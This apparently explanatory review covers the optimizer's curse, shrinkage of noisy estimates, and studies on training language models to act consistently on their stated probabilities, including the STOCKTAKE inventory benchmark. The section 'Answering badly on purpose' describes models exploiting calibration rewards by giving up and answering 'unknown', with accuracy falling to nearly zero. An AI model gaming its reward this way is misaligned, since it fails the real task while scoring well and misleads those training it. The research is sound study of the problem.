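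When the prompt gave the player $10,000 and 100 games at a fixed price, about half of the models bid the whole budget, at $100 a game. A player who does this has a more than 98% chance of losing money. The models had bid cautiously in the familiar version of the puzzle, but many stopped doing so when the prompt included a budget they could bid in full.

### Why the highest estimate is usually too high

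Even a complete expected value can mislead, because its inputs are estimates. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) analyses what happens when a decision-maker estimates the value of several options and picks the highest.

Suppose a firm is considering ten projects that are all worth nothing. It estimates the value of each with an independent, normally distributed error that has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the ten averages about 1.54, because it is the one with the most favorable error. If a project costs 1 to start, the firm will find one that seems worth starting about 82% of the time, and it will lose its money each time it starts one.

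The overestimate grows with the number of options. In *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, Muehlhauser (2011) gives an average highest estimate of 0.85 for three worthless options and about 2 for thirty. A language model that proposes thirty ideas and estimates the value of each would face the same problem, even without the overconfidence that Barkan and colleagues found.

Real differences between the options reduce the curse. A correction by Smith and Winkler (2007) gives these results for three options whose true values are evenly spaced, again with errors of standard deviation 1:

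| Gap between neighbouring options | Average disappointment | Chance of picking the best |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

The original paper had put the disappointment at only 0.22 for a gap of 1, because of an error in the simulation.

Disappointment does not mean the choice was wrong. If the options are of the same kind and the estimates are equally noisy, the option with the highest estimate is still the best bet, and the firm should just expect less from it. The choice itself goes wrong when some estimates are noisier than others. A reader of Muehlhauser's article illustrated this with ten boxes of coins. One box was correctly labeled as holding 50. The labels on the other nine had random errors of up to about 20 coins, and the highest of them was 60. All nine boxes held 45 coins, so anyone who trusted the highest label would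 have got 45 coins instead of 50.

### Pulling an estimate towards the average

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with what is already known about similar options. Statisticians call this shrinkage because it pulls extreme estimates towards the average.

Suppose that projects of a certain kind are worth 80 on average, with a standard deviation of 50. A firm estimates that a new one is worth 140, but the estimate has an error with a standard deviation of 100. If both the values and the errors follow a bell curve, the corrected estimate is:

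80 + w × (140 − 80), where w = 50² / (50² + 100²) = 0.2

This comes to 92. If the alternative is a certain 100, the firm should take the 100, even though the original estimate favoured the project. The 92 is also an expected value, and it is based on more of what the firm knows than the original estimate was, so the choice does not depend on risk aversion.

By the same formula, the decision would change if a better study of the project, with an error below about 71, raised the corrected estimate above 100. It would also change if the values of similar past projects had a standard deviation of 80 instead of 50, which would make the corrected estimate about 103.

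GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), by the charity evaluator's co-founder Holden Karnofsky, turns this reasoning into a general warning. It gives the example of choosing between a new restaurant with three reviews averaging 5 stars and an older one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Most people would trust the older one. A beer-rating site that Karnofsky cites corrects for small numbers of reviews by adding ten imaginary reviews at the site's average, 3.66, to each beer's record. The same formula would give the new restaurant 3.97 and the older one 4.70.

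This method also works for supplier B. Suppose similar suppliers deliver 40% of the time, and the firm gives that rate as much weight as 20 orders. If B has delivered 6 of its 10 orders, its corrected probability is (6 + 8) / (10 + 20), or about 0.467. That is just below the break-even probability of 0.475, so the firm should choose A, assuming A's figure comes from a long record. If B has delivered 60 of 100 orders, its corrected probability is (60 + 8) / (100 + 20), or about 0.57, so B is the better choice and "We hardly know B" is no longer a good objection.

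Karnofsky was mainly concerned with rough estimates of enormous benefits. In the thought experiment known as Pascal's mugging, a stranger demands $10 and threatens to harm a vast number of people if refused. Even if we think the threat is 99.99% likely to be empty, the stranger can make paying seem worthwhile by naming a large enough number. Karnofsky instead treats the claim as a very noisy estimate. If ordinary actions have an average value of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the stranger's claim of X has an error as large as X, the corrected value is X / (X² + 1). A claim of 10 is then worth about 0.1 and a claim of 1,000 about 0.001, so exaggerating makes the threat less effective.

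The philosopher Toby Ord replied in the comments that all this counts against using raw estimates, which nobody should mistake for expected values, and not against maximising expected value. Ord also denied that a bell curve is the right description in cases like the mugging. This is a serious objection, because a bell curve makes a value 1,000 standard deviations from the mean practically impossible before anyone looks at the evidence. If extreme values are merely rare, a large claim with decent evidence deserves more weight than Karnofsky's formula gives it.

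Dario Amodei, who worked out the mathematics for the post and now runs the AI company Anthropic, thought Ord's distinction missed the practical point. In his view, maximising expected value may be the right goal, but writing down probabilities and multiplying them is often a poor way to reach it. He also warned that the language of expected value is "dangerously seductive", because doubts seem to vanish once the numbers are written down. A figure can therefore persuade people for bad reasons, just as a sentence can. Another commenter, Jonah S, agreed about this danger but preferred to combine intuition with explicit calculation, because the benefits of two charities may differ by many powers of ten and intuition alone often misses the difference.

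In Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019), a former GiveWell analyst points out that shrinkage needs a record of how similar options turned out, which most charitable programmes lack. Karnofsky's answer was to rely on an intuitive sense of what is normal, but the analyst objects that a hunch is not a probability distribution and that calling the result Bayesian makes it sound more rigorous than it is. The objection does not apply to suppliers, loans and other repeated decisions with records. Elsewhere, the average and the spread are further guesses, and changing one of them can reverse the decision, as it did when the standard deviation went from 50 to 80.

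### A rule for admitting objections

In each of these cases, whoever rightly rejected the first calculation could have said what was wrong with it. The professor's broken leg and B's short record each changed a probability, and the bank's limit changed the payoffs. This suggests that a verbal objection to a calculated result should change the decision only by changing a probability, a payoff or a constraint, and that someone must then redo the calculation. A constraint is a condition that an option must meet to be considered at all.

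Here is how the rule would treat five objections to supplier B, each taken separately:

| Objection | What changes | Values of A and B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A is more reliable" | Nothing, as 0.95 and 0.60 already include this | 950 and 1,200 | B |
| "B failed again yesterday" | B's record goes from 60 of 100 to 60 of 101 | 950 and 1,188 | B |
| "B has raised its prices" | The gain from a delivery by B falls from 2,000 to 1,700 | 950 and 1,020 | B |
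| "A failure would lose us a customer worth 1,000" | Each failure now costs 1,000 | 900 and 800 | A |
| "Our contract requires a 90% chance of delivery" | B is no longer allowed | 950 and none | A |

All five objections could sound equally convincing in a meeting. The rule stops the firm from counting A's reliability twice, and it counts yesterday's failure only as a loss of 12 in B's value. It still allows the two objections that should change the decision.

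This test would have caught some of the errors in earlier experiments. A cheerful picture of a basketball player doesn't change any probability or payoff in Zheng's investment game. GPT-4o argued that a risky play might set off a comeback, but passing the test would have required a probability and a value for that comeback, and Payne's story included neither.

A model that prefers A could still follow the rule dishonestly, by lowering its estimate of B's chance of delivery until the calculation favours A. But the rule at least turns a vague preference into a figure that somebody can check. Requiring the model to give its revised estimate and the evidence for it before it sees the break-even probability would help.

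Selective scrutiny is harder to detect because an assistant that looks for problems only with the option it dislikes will find some, and each one may be genuine. Dawes makes the same point about fairness in admissions. A committee that accepts a student with a low score because of a special talent also rejects someone with a higher score, who may have an equally impressive talent that the committee never looked for. The optimizer's curse seems to be a reason to scrutinize the leading option more than the others, since the highest estimate is the most likely to be inflated. An assistant can address both concerns by first applying the same shrinkage formula to every option, then investigating the leading option and its closest rival equally hard.

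GiveWell's *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty* rejects part of the rule. It holds that people should be more hesitant to act when the reasoning behind a probability is shaky, even if they have already adjusted the probability for their doubts. If the adjustment covered every doubt, the extra hesitation counts those doubts twice, the same mistake as giving A a bonus for reliability. But people rarely know that they have covered everything, and a calculation with many guessed inputs probably has faults nobody has listed. Extra hesitation is then reasonable, although it is unclear how much is enough.

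### Objections that do not fit into the sum

Rights are difficult to express as probabilities or payoffs. A clinic might earn 50,000 by selling its patients' records without their consent. "They never agreed to this" is a decisive objection even if the patients would never find out and nobody would lose any money. The rule can account for this objection by treating consent as a constraint, which excludes the sale from the options.

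That solution works less well when a violation is possible but not certain. Every large supplier may have some chance of using forced labour, perhaps 1% for one and 0.1% for another. If any chance disqualifies a supplier, the firm may have nobody left to buy from. The firm could avoid this by setting a maximum acceptable chance, but it would have to choose that maximum on moral grounds because the expected value calculation cannot determine it. If the firm instead assigned violations a monetary cost, a large enough profit could always justify one, which a believer in rights denies.

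Rules cause trouble for a different reason, because they are useful partly because nobody reopens them for each case. In Chun and Elkins's lending example, the minimum credit score was 680 and the applicant had 672. The expected profit on that loan might well be positive, but a lender who recalculates for everyone with a moving story treats other applicants unfairly and gives everyone a reason to invent a story. The better calculation compares policies, such as a minimum of 680, a minimum of 670 and a case-by-case review, over all the people who would apply under each. A model that receives one application at a time usually lacks the information for this, so it should normally follow the existing rule and tell the lender if the rule seems too strict.

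Sometimes nobody knows the probability. Coverage Critic describes trying to estimate the chance that a speculative technology will arrive within a lifetime. The first guess is 1 in 10,000, the second is 1 in 100, and the compromise is 1 in 1,000. Imagine a project that costs 1,000 and would bring in 1 million if the technology arrived. Its expected value is a loss of 900 under the first guess, a gain of 9,000 under the second, and zero under the compromise. Redoing the calculation would only make the answer look more precise than it is.

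The usual reply is that people have to act anyway and so must settle on some probability, as Coverage Critic quotes Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute saying. But often they only need to know whether the probability is above or below break-even. If the project cost 50 instead of 1,000, both guesses would favour it. When the plausible range includes the break-even point, as it does at a cost of 1,000, the calculation doesn't settle the choice. A model should then give the range and the break-even probability instead of a recommendation that depends on an arbitrary guess.

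An objection may also reflect a value that the calculation omits. If the person raising it can't give a figure, applying the rule strictly would exclude a legitimate concern. A model can avoid this by asking what the person is worried about and how much it matters, but only if it notices the omission.

Dawes describes a case where this kind of questioning worked. In 1974, the Denver police wanted to replace their standard ammunition with hollow-point bullets, which they said were better at stopping an attacker from shooting back. Opponents, including the American Civil Liberties Union, said these bullets caused far worse injuries. Each side found ballistics experts to support its preferred bullet.

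The researchers Hammond and Adelman separated what the city wanted from what each bullet did. They asked the policymakers which effects mattered, and the main answers were stopping an attacker, the risk of serious injury and the risk to bystanders. Ballistics experts then rated the available bullets on each effect. The policymakers could not agree how to weight the effects, so Hammond and Adelman weighted them equally.

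The city council adopted the bullet with the best total. It was more effective than the standard bullet and less likely to cause serious injury, and it was also less likely to injure than the one the police chief had recommended. The equal weights were a compromise between people with different values. All but eight of the bullets were worse than some other bullet on both effectiveness and harm, so any reasonable weights would have selected one of those eight, but a city that cared more about bystanders might have chosen a different one.

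## Training small models to act on their own probability estimates

If an objection should change a decision only through a probability, a payoff or a constraint, a model must keep its probability estimate steady when only the payoffs change, and then choose the option that the estimate and the payoffs favour. *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) tested whether supervised fine-tuning could teach this to six small open models, three from Gemma 4 (E2B, E4B and 12B) and three from Qwen3.5 (2B, 4B and 9B). A hospital or bank may need a model this small because its data cannot leave its own computers, or because each answer has to be fast and cheap.

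### When a 15% chance is enough to act

Every decision in the study has the same structure. An event may or may not happen, and the model must either act or hold. Acting is a mistake if the event does not happen, and holding is a mistake if it does. If p is the probability of the event, the expected costs are:

- acting: (1 − p) × cost of acting wrongly
- holding: p × cost of holding wrongly

Setting them equal gives the break-even probability:

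cost of acting wrongly / (cost of acting wrongly + cost of holding wrongly)

The model should act if p is at least this high and hold otherwise.

One case describes a 27-year-old student who has passed none of nine university courses, and the model must decide whether to offer academic support. Unneeded support costs 100 and a missed dropout costs 1,000, so the break-even probability is 100 / 1,100, or about 0.091. If a model estimates the chance of dropping out at 0.15, the expected cost is 0.85 × 100 = 85 for offering support and 0.15 × 1,000 = 150 for waiting. Waiting costs 65 more on average, even though "The student probably won't drop out" is true at 0.15 and sounds like a reason to wait.

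The same formula gives the 0.8 cutoff in Zheng's stock-and-bond game, where buying a bad stock costs $8 on average compared with the bond and passing up a good one costs $2.

### One decision in eight wordings

Yamin and colleagues took ten cases from each of 20 public datasets, on subjects such as loan defaults, machine failures and phishing websites, and wrote them out as prose. They first asked each model five times for the probability of the event, without mentioning any actions or payoffs, and averaged the answers. Then, in a new conversation, they gave the model the same evidence with a decision to make, and asked it to state a probability and choose an action.

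Five pairs of costs produced break-even probabilities of 0.091, 0.167, 0.5, 0.833 and 0.909. Asking whether the event is more likely than not is therefore the right test for only one of the five. The researchers also described each decision in eight ways, which fall into four types. For the student, they would look roughly like this:

| Type | Acting | Holding |
|---|---|---|
| Protection | Pay 100 for support | Lose 1,100 if the student drops out |
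| Bet | Stake 100 to win 1,000 if the student drops out | Decline the bet |
| Sure payment | Receive 1,100 only if the student drops out | Receive 100 for certain |
| Ratio | Act, when a missed event is 10 times as costly as a false alarm | Hold |

The break-even probability is 0.091 in every row, although no prompt stated it. In the protection wording, the full loss from a missed dropout is 1,100, but support would have cost 100, so the college ends up 1,000 worse off than if it had provided support.

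The study measures two kinds of failure. Belief distortion is the average difference between the probability a model gives from the evidence alone and the one it gives when the payoffs are included. Decision error is the share of choices that contradict the probability stated in the same answer. Suppose a model first puts the student's risk at 0.15, then lowers it to 0.05 when given the costs, and waits. Waiting is consistent with 0.05, so this is not a decision error, but the estimate has changed by 0.10 without new evidence. If the model still gives 0.15 and waits, its choice contradicts its unchanged estimate, which is a knowing-doing gap.

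A model's answers also vary at random, so some difference between the two probabilities is unavoidable. Yamin and colleagues estimated this noise by repeating prompts, subtracted its square from the square of the measured difference, and took the square root. If the measured difference were 0.13 and noise alone would produce 0.05, the excess would be √(0.13² − 0.05²) = 0.12.

### What the training examples contain

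In each training example for a decision, the target answer contains the model's own average probability and the action it implies. One version of the training used only these two items. Another added a written argument that combined the model's own reasoning about the evidence with a program-generated calculation comparing the options at that probability.

The researchers wanted to teach the step from belief to action, so they did not use the true outcomes as targets. Training on outcomes would also have taught the model about students, loans and machines. Outcomes would also be misleading labels for a single decision. Of 100 students with a 15% risk of dropping out, about 85 will stay, and each of them would become an example in which waiting was right, even though supporting all 100 costs less than supporting none. ToolPoker also avoided this problem by rewarding the model for matching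 a solver, but this taught the model to follow an outside calculation instead of its own estimate.

The targets are based on the assumption that only the stated costs matter. For a risk-averse decision maker, the training data could use utilities instead of costs. *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (2025) did this with lotteries, labelling each one with the option preferred under a chosen utility function. Its target answers were single letters, so the model had no calculation to imitate.

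Yamin and colleagues tested whether the models had learned a procedure or only memorised formats. They kept five of the 20 subjects out of training, including wildfires and heart disease, and trained each model eight times, leaving out a different pair of wordings each time. In four of these runs, the pair made up a whole type, so the training data had no examples of that payoff structure. In the other four, a related wording remained.

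### Results for the six models

When the untrained models had to answer without writing anything else, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probability they had just stated. Larger models were hardly better. Training on short answers reduced these errors for every model in every test, and the improvement carried over almost fully to new subjects. New payoff structures were much harder, and the trained models still contradicted their stated probabilities in 16% to 43% of those decisions.

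Written calculations worked better. The table compares decision errors for untrained models, prompted to reason first, with those of models trained on written calculations:

| Model | Untrained, reasoning first | Trained, familiar wordings | Trained, new payoff structures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E2B | 15% to 50% | Several times lower | No worse than untrained |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 15% to 50% | Several times lower | Worse than untrained |
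| Gemma 4 12B | 5% to 8% | Under 2% | No worse than untrained |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 15% to 50% | Several times lower | No worse than untrained |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 5% to 8% | Under 2% | Worse than untrained |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 5% to 8% | Under 2% | Worse than untrained |

For Gemma 12B and the two larger Qwen models, most of the improvement came from asking for the reasoning first, which needs no training. Training then removed most of the remaining errors, but only when the payoffs had a form familiar from training. For decisions that look different from the training examples, the untrained model with a good prompt might do better.

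New structures may cause trouble because a model that has learned from the layout which option to favour would get some of them backwards, although the researchers did not test this explanation. In the protection wording, the model should take the option with a certain cost when the event is likely, whereas in the sure-payment wording it should take the certain option when the event is unlikely. The labels also conflict, since one prompt uses "HOLD" for doing nothing about the event and another uses "HOLD OUT" for waiting to be paid if it happens.

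The payoffs also changed the untrained models' probability estimates. When the models answered directly, the excess distortion was 0.16 to 0.24, enough to move an estimate across a break-even probability of 0.091 or 0.167. Training on short answers cut it to between 0.02 and 0.12. The new wordings made almost no difference to distortion, but it was two to three times as large on new subjects as on familiar ones. Written calculations reduced distortion in the four smaller models but had little or no benefit for Gemma 12B and Qwen 9B.

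Neither measure shows whether a model that waits at 0.15 was satisfied with "probably not" or made a mistake with the payoffs.

### Noticing that a cost is missing

It is easy to write a persuasive recommendation without knowing the cost of a mistake. Yamin and colleagues therefore removed one or both costs from half of the decisions and put an irrelevant sentence of similar length in their place. In the student's case, a statement that the intervention takes about 45 minutes replaced the cost of unneeded support. When a cost was missing, the model had to state a probability, say which cost was missing and make no decision. Otherwise, it had to decide as before.

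Untrained models that answered directly classified only 11% to 43% of the cases correctly. The researchers say that these models rarely noticed a missing cost. But a model that always answered "enough information" would have been right half the time, so the untrained models must also have reported gaps that did not exist or given unusable answers. Asking them to reason, or showing them a worked example, raised the best result to 87%.

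After training on short answers, Gemma E2B classified 85% of cases correctly, and the other five models classified at least 93% correctly. But the same models contradicted their own probability estimates in 12% to 27% of the complete cases. Learning to both spot gaps and weigh costs in a single answer seems to have made the models worse at weighing costs.

The remedy was to divide the work between two trained copies of a model. The first copy checks whether both costs are present. If either is missing, it identifies what is missing and stops. Otherwise it passes the case to the second copy, which was trained only on complete decisions with written calculations. For five of the six models, this system gave the right classification and, where needed, a consistent decision in 88% to 99% of cases. Gemma E2B, which was the weakest at checking, did slightly better as a single model.

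The test is easier than ordinary use in one respect, because each question listed the possible gaps and asked which applied. It is also stricter than a user might want. A model that estimates the student's risk of dropping out at 0.15, and is given a cost of 1,000 for a missed dropout, can calculate that support is worthwhile if unneeded support costs less than about 176. That answer would often be enough for the college to decide, and it is more useful than a refusal.

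### A consistent model can still be wrong

None of these scores depends on whether the student drops out. Suppose students with this record drop out 30% of the time, but a model estimates 5% and waits. The study would count this decision as correct because it is consistent with the model's estimate, yet waiting costs the college 300 on average, which is 230 more than support would cost. Yamin and colleagues acknowledge that their measures assess coherence, not accuracy.

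Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, separate the two sources of loss. The belief loss is how much a decider would lose by acting correctly on the model's stated probability. The rest, called the optimisation residual, comes from choosing an action other than the one that probability implies. In the example, the whole 230 is belief loss. If the model had said 30% and still waited, the whole 230 would be residual. If it had said 5% but offered support, the residual would be −230 and cancel the belief loss, because the model would have made a good choice that its stated probability did not support.

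### Rewards that make honesty pay

Reducing the belief loss requires calibrated probabilities, which match how often events happen. For example, about 30% of the students given a 30% risk of dropping out should drop out. A reward that penalises the model by its Brier score encourages calibration. This score is the squared difference between the model's probability and the outcome, which is recorded as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not.

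If the true chance is p and the model reports q, the average penalty is:

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The model cannot change p(1 − p), so the penalty is lowest when q equals p. For a student with a 30% risk, the average penalty is 0.21 for reporting 0.30, about 0.27 for reporting 0.05 and 0.30 for reporting 0. *ConfTuner* (2025) explains that this is why classifiers trained on this score tend to become calibrated without separate instruction about confidence.

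Sun and colleagues show that, when the two error costs are scaled to add up to 1, the squared-error penalty is twice the cost of acting on the reported probability, averaged over every break-even probability from 0 to 1. Training with this penalty in effect prepares a model for users whose error costs are not yet known. But this assumes that someone then applies the right break-even probability to the estimate.

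Many reasoning models are trained with a simple reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. In *Narrow Decision Models*, Antunes, Schmith and colleagues (2026) expect this to make models overconfident, and a small calculation supports them. Suppose a model assigns probability q to "yes", training samples its answer with that probability, and the true chance of "yes" is 0.3. The average reward is 0.3q + 0.7(1 − q) = 0.7 − 0.4q, which is highest at q = 0. The reward therefore pushes the model towards being certain of "no", when it should be only 70% sure.

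Subtracting the probability the model gave its answer from the reward corrects this. A right answer given with probability 0.99 then receives a reward of only 0.01, while a wrong one receives −0.99. Antunes and colleagues show that the average training update is then exactly half the update from squared error. When the correct answer is known in advance, they prefer to train on the scoring rule directly, because random draws only add noise.

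### Answering badly on purpose

A right-or-wrong reward doesn't depend on the confidence a language model states in its reply, so a lucky guess stated with 99% confidence earns as much as a careful correct answer. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, after removing some of the paragraphs. After ordinary right-or-wrong training, the model's stated confidence differed from its success rate by 0.37 on average and was no better than chance at distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones.

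Adding a squared-error penalty for the stated confidence reduced the average difference to 0.03 and hardly changed accuracy, which was 62.1% with the penalty and 63.0% without it. The benefit carried over only partly to six other sets of questions, where the difference was 0.40 before training, 0.46 after right-or-wrong training and 0.21 with the added penalty.

The squared-error penalty cannot simply replace the reward for being right. A model that writes "unknown" with 0% confidence is certain to be wrong, says so, and pays no penalty. If a model has a chance p of answering correctly and reports it honestly, its average reward under three schemes is:

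| Reward | Formula | p = 0 | p = 0.3 | p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared-error penalty only | −p(1 − p) | 0 | −0.21 | −0.16 |
| 1 for a right answer, minus the penalty | p² | 0 | 0.09 | 0.64 |
| 1 for a right answer, minus twice the penalty | 2p² − p | 0 | −0.12 | 0.48 |

Giving up is the best policy under the penalty alone. When the penalty is doubled, giving up is best on any question where the model's estimated chance of being wrong is above 50%. Only the middle scheme always gives a better answer a higher reward.

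Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, observed all three patterns in Qwen2.5-3B. With the penalty alone, the model's accuracy fell to nearly zero on every set of questions. On the hardest questions in a set like Damani and colleagues', its accuracy was 21.0% with a right-or-wrong reward, 20.3% with the single penalty and 9.6% with the doubled penalty. The right-or-wrong reward generally produced the most overconfident models.

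This loophole exists only when the model can influence whether it is right. A model that predicts whether a student will drop out cannot make the outcome easier to predict by performing worse, so squared error alone is a safe reward for that task.

### Better beliefs and better choices

Training a model's probabilities does not guarantee that it will use them. Sun and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B by reinforcement learning in four ways and tested it on hail warnings, among other tasks. An expert-built weather model supplied the true probabilities, and the costs of a false alarm and a missed storm varied. The table shows how much each kind of training changed the average loss, on a scale where 1 is the largest possible loss:

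| Training | Belief loss | Total loss, choice asked separately | Total loss, choice made after stating a probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities only | −0.125 | −0.024 | −0.111 |
| Choices only | −0.020 | −0.184 | −0.032 |
| Both, in separate examples | −0.136 | −0.159 | −0.123 |
| A probability, then a choice that follows from it | −0.136 | −0.008 | −0.122 |

Training on probabilities alone made the model's estimates much better, but barely improved its warnings when it chose in a separate conversation. The same training made Llama 3.1 8B's choices in a separate conversation much worse, raising the total loss by 0.228. When trained on choices alone, Qwen issued far better warnings without learning much about the probability of hail, which suggests that it learned a shortcut from the evidence to the action. Most of this improvement over the untrained model disappeared when the model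 had to state a probability first, partly because the untrained model already chose better in that format.

The method closest to Yamin and colleagues' trains a model to state a probability and then make a choice that matches it. This worked well only when the model could see the probability it had written, so a firm that trains a model this way should keep asking for the probability and the choice in the same conversation. Training on separate examples of each skill gave smaller gains in some tests, but the gains depended less on how the question was asked.

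Acting on a belief can also mean delaying a decision until the evidence is good enough. Sin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs*, trained three vision-language models to gather evidence before answering. In one task, an object is under one of four cups. After lifting two, the model may write that the object could be under either of the others. It should then lift another cup, but before this training the models often guessed. Depending on the model and task, they answered in 3% to 68% of the turns in which the evidence was insufficient and their notes still listed several possibilities. The prompt had told them to wait until the evidence identified the answer.

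Because the simulator knows the rules of the game, it can calculate which answers the evidence still allows. Sin and colleagues used this to reward each step. When it was too early to answer, lifting another cup earned about 0 and guessing earned about −7, even if the guess was right. After training, the models guessed in only 0.1% to 2.2% of those turns. Their notes were not consistently more accurate than before, and their answers were no more accurate when given the same amount of evidence. They did better overall because they gathered more evidence before answering. This is unusually clear evidence that training can narrow the knowing-doing gap without making the models' beliefs more accurate.

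### Larger models

The closest comparable training of larger models targeted their probability estimates rather than their choices. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-OSS-120B on about 7,000 questions about news events whose outcomes were known to the researchers but not to the model. A squared-error reward lowered the model's average squared error on new questions from 0.186 to 0.165. Always answering with the overall frequency of 28.5% would have scored about 0.204. The average gap between the model's probabilities and the actual frequencies fell from 0.110 to 0.057. A reward based on the logarithm of the probability reduced the gap to 0.043, but the main comparison used one training run per reward, so this small difference is uncertain.

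Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)* describes similar training of the same model on about 10,000 questions. On a scale where 0 means always answering 50% and 100 means perfect foresight, the model's score rose from 38.6 to 45.8, slightly above Gemini 3 Pro's. The model received background research on each question and tools for building a forecast. Without the research and tools, training raised its score by only about 3 points. A published recipe, Thinking Machines' *Forecasting with RL*, applies the squared-error reward to the newer Qwen3.8-27B and GLM-5.3. These projects scored forecasts and did not have the trained models weigh the consequences of acting on them.

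Large models may need less training to act on their own probability estimates if they can reason first. When Sun and colleagues let GPT-5.5 reason at its medium setting, its choices agreed with its separately stated probabilities 98.4% of the time, and 100% of the time when they gave it those probabilities directly. With reasoning switched off, agreement was 87.0%, and supplying the probabilities raised it only to 87.7%. The model may have ignored the supplied probabilities, but it seems more likely that it had trouble comparing the costs without reasoning.

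## Testing whether a system's choices follow its figures

When a prompt states the loss from each mistake, as in the student-support cases, the model's probability estimate determines which action it should take, and anyone can check whether it took that action. Most real work is harder to check. For example, a purchasing system places orders every week, its costs depend on events it cannot observe, and a bad month may result from bad luck rather than bad decisions.

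Scoring such a system against the best result anyone could have achieved can mislead, because it penalizes the system for not knowing the future. In the two-supplier example, choosing B is worth 1,200 on average and choosing A is worth 950. If the two suppliers' deliveries are unrelated, a buyer who knew in advance whether B would deliver could use A whenever B was going to fail, which is worth 0.60 × 2,000 + 0.40 × 950 = 1,580 on average. By that standard, a firm that correctly chooses B falls 380 short. A firm that chooses A falls 630 short, of which 380 comes from not knowing the future and only 250 from choosing badly.

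*The belief-action gap in language model agents* divides losses this way for gpt-oss-20b, a small reasoning model that had to fetch a key and reach a goal in a grid. When the model reasoned before moving, the loss from acting against its estimated beliefs fell from 0.467 to 0.268. The loss from uncertainty about its situation rose from 0.214 to 0.314, so the total fell only from 0.681 to 0.582. Comparing the model only with an all-knowing reference would have shown just this smaller drop. These figures are rough because the researchers inferred the model's values from its moves. The inferred values predicted only 45% of new moves with reasoning and 29% without it, compared with 25% for random guessing among four directions.

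### Managing stock for 26 weeks

*STOCKTAKE* (July 2026) applies a fairer comparison to a longer task. A model manages stock for an electronics importer over 26 simulated weeks. Demand, the supplier's health, freight prices, port congestion, product quality and the state of a canal all change without notice. Each week the model reads a dashboard of noisy indicators, such as waiting times at the port, then places an order and writes down its reasons.

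Sea freight normally costs $4 a unit and takes three weeks, while air freight costs $15 and takes one. Each missed sale costs $20. Ignoring storage costs and any later use of the unit, flying one in pays only if the chance that it prevents a missed sale is above 15/20, or 75%. A correct diagnosis, such as "the port is congested", may therefore not be enough to justify air freight.

The reference is a program that reads the same dashboard. It uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of each hidden condition, simulates about 200 possible futures and takes the cheapest action from a short list. The benchmark also has a floor, a simple rule that tops up the stock to a fixed level every week and ignores all the warning signs. The skill score places a model between the two:

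skill = (floor's cost − model's cost) / (floor's cost − reference's cost)

In one simulated world, the floor cost $9,101, the reference averaged $6,932 and Claude Sonnet 5 spent $8,539. Its skill score was therefore (9,101 − 8,539) / (9,101 − 6,932), or 0.26. A model that spends more than the floor gets a negative score.

Two other measures use the written reasons. Detection lag is the number of weeks between the start of a problem and the first time the model names it. The knowing-doing rate covers the weeks in which the model correctly named a current problem, and is the share of them in which it still ran out of stock. The results over 50 simulated worlds were:

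| Model | Problems named | Average lag, in weeks | Knowing-doing rate | Skill | Worlds in which it beat the floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 88% | 0.40 | 26% | 0.62 | 42 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88% | 0.42 | 34% | 0.49 | 40 |
| Grok 4.5 | 87% | 0.32 | 24% | −0.13 | 21 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84% | 0.32 | 26% | −0.23 | 28 |

The models noticed problems about equally well, but their costs differed greatly. Grok and DeepSeek named problems fastest but did worse on average than a rule that ignored every sign of a problem.

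The knowing-doing rate is a poor guide to which model is better. Grok has the lowest rate, but a model can avoid shortages by spending too much on protection. Problems that are easy to notice also tend to be severe, which is presumably why all four models ran out of stock more often in weeks when they had named the problem than when they had missed it. Some shortages also resulted from orders placed weeks earlier.

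The records show models both overreacting and underreacting to disruptions. During a two-week canal closure, DeepSeek fixed its freight rate for four weeks, flew in stock and ordered 80 more units, although it already had 117 in transit and sold about 20 a week. When the port was congested, Claude ordered nothing, even though it had been out of stock for two weeks. It cited "a very large pipeline" of 104 units in transit, but those units were held up by the congestion it had diagnosed. The reference kept placing modest orders, which arrived as the port cleared.

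Deb and Krishnan, who built the benchmark, conclude that the models fail mainly at acting rather than at understanding the situation, but their evidence doesn't fully support this. Claude named the congestion but seems to have misjudged when its stock would arrive, which is an error of understanding. The reference also uses the true chance that congestion will last another week, while the models get only a description in words. Asking each model every week how long it expects a problem to last would show whether it acted against a good estimate or followed a bad one.

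### Checking a stated probability without knowing the costs

STOCKTAKE can score a decision because the benchmark sets every cost. In medicine, people may disagree about how bad a missed illness is compared with a false alarm. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, February 2026) introduces two tests that do not require agreement on that comparison.

Researchers asked a model for the probability that a patient was ill and, in a separate conversation, for a decision to diagnose the illness, rule it out or defer. They knew which patients were ill. The sufficiency test checks whether the decision contains information that the probability left out. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 30% probability of being ill and diagnoses 20 of them. If 12 of those 20 are ill, compared with 18 of the other 80, the model's decisions distinguished between patients to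 whom it had given the same probability, so they used information that the probability left out.

The direction test checks whether choices shift towards the actions that are more valuable when the patient is ill as the stated risk rises. Both tests are needed because a model that reports random probabilities and makes random decisions would pass the sufficiency test.

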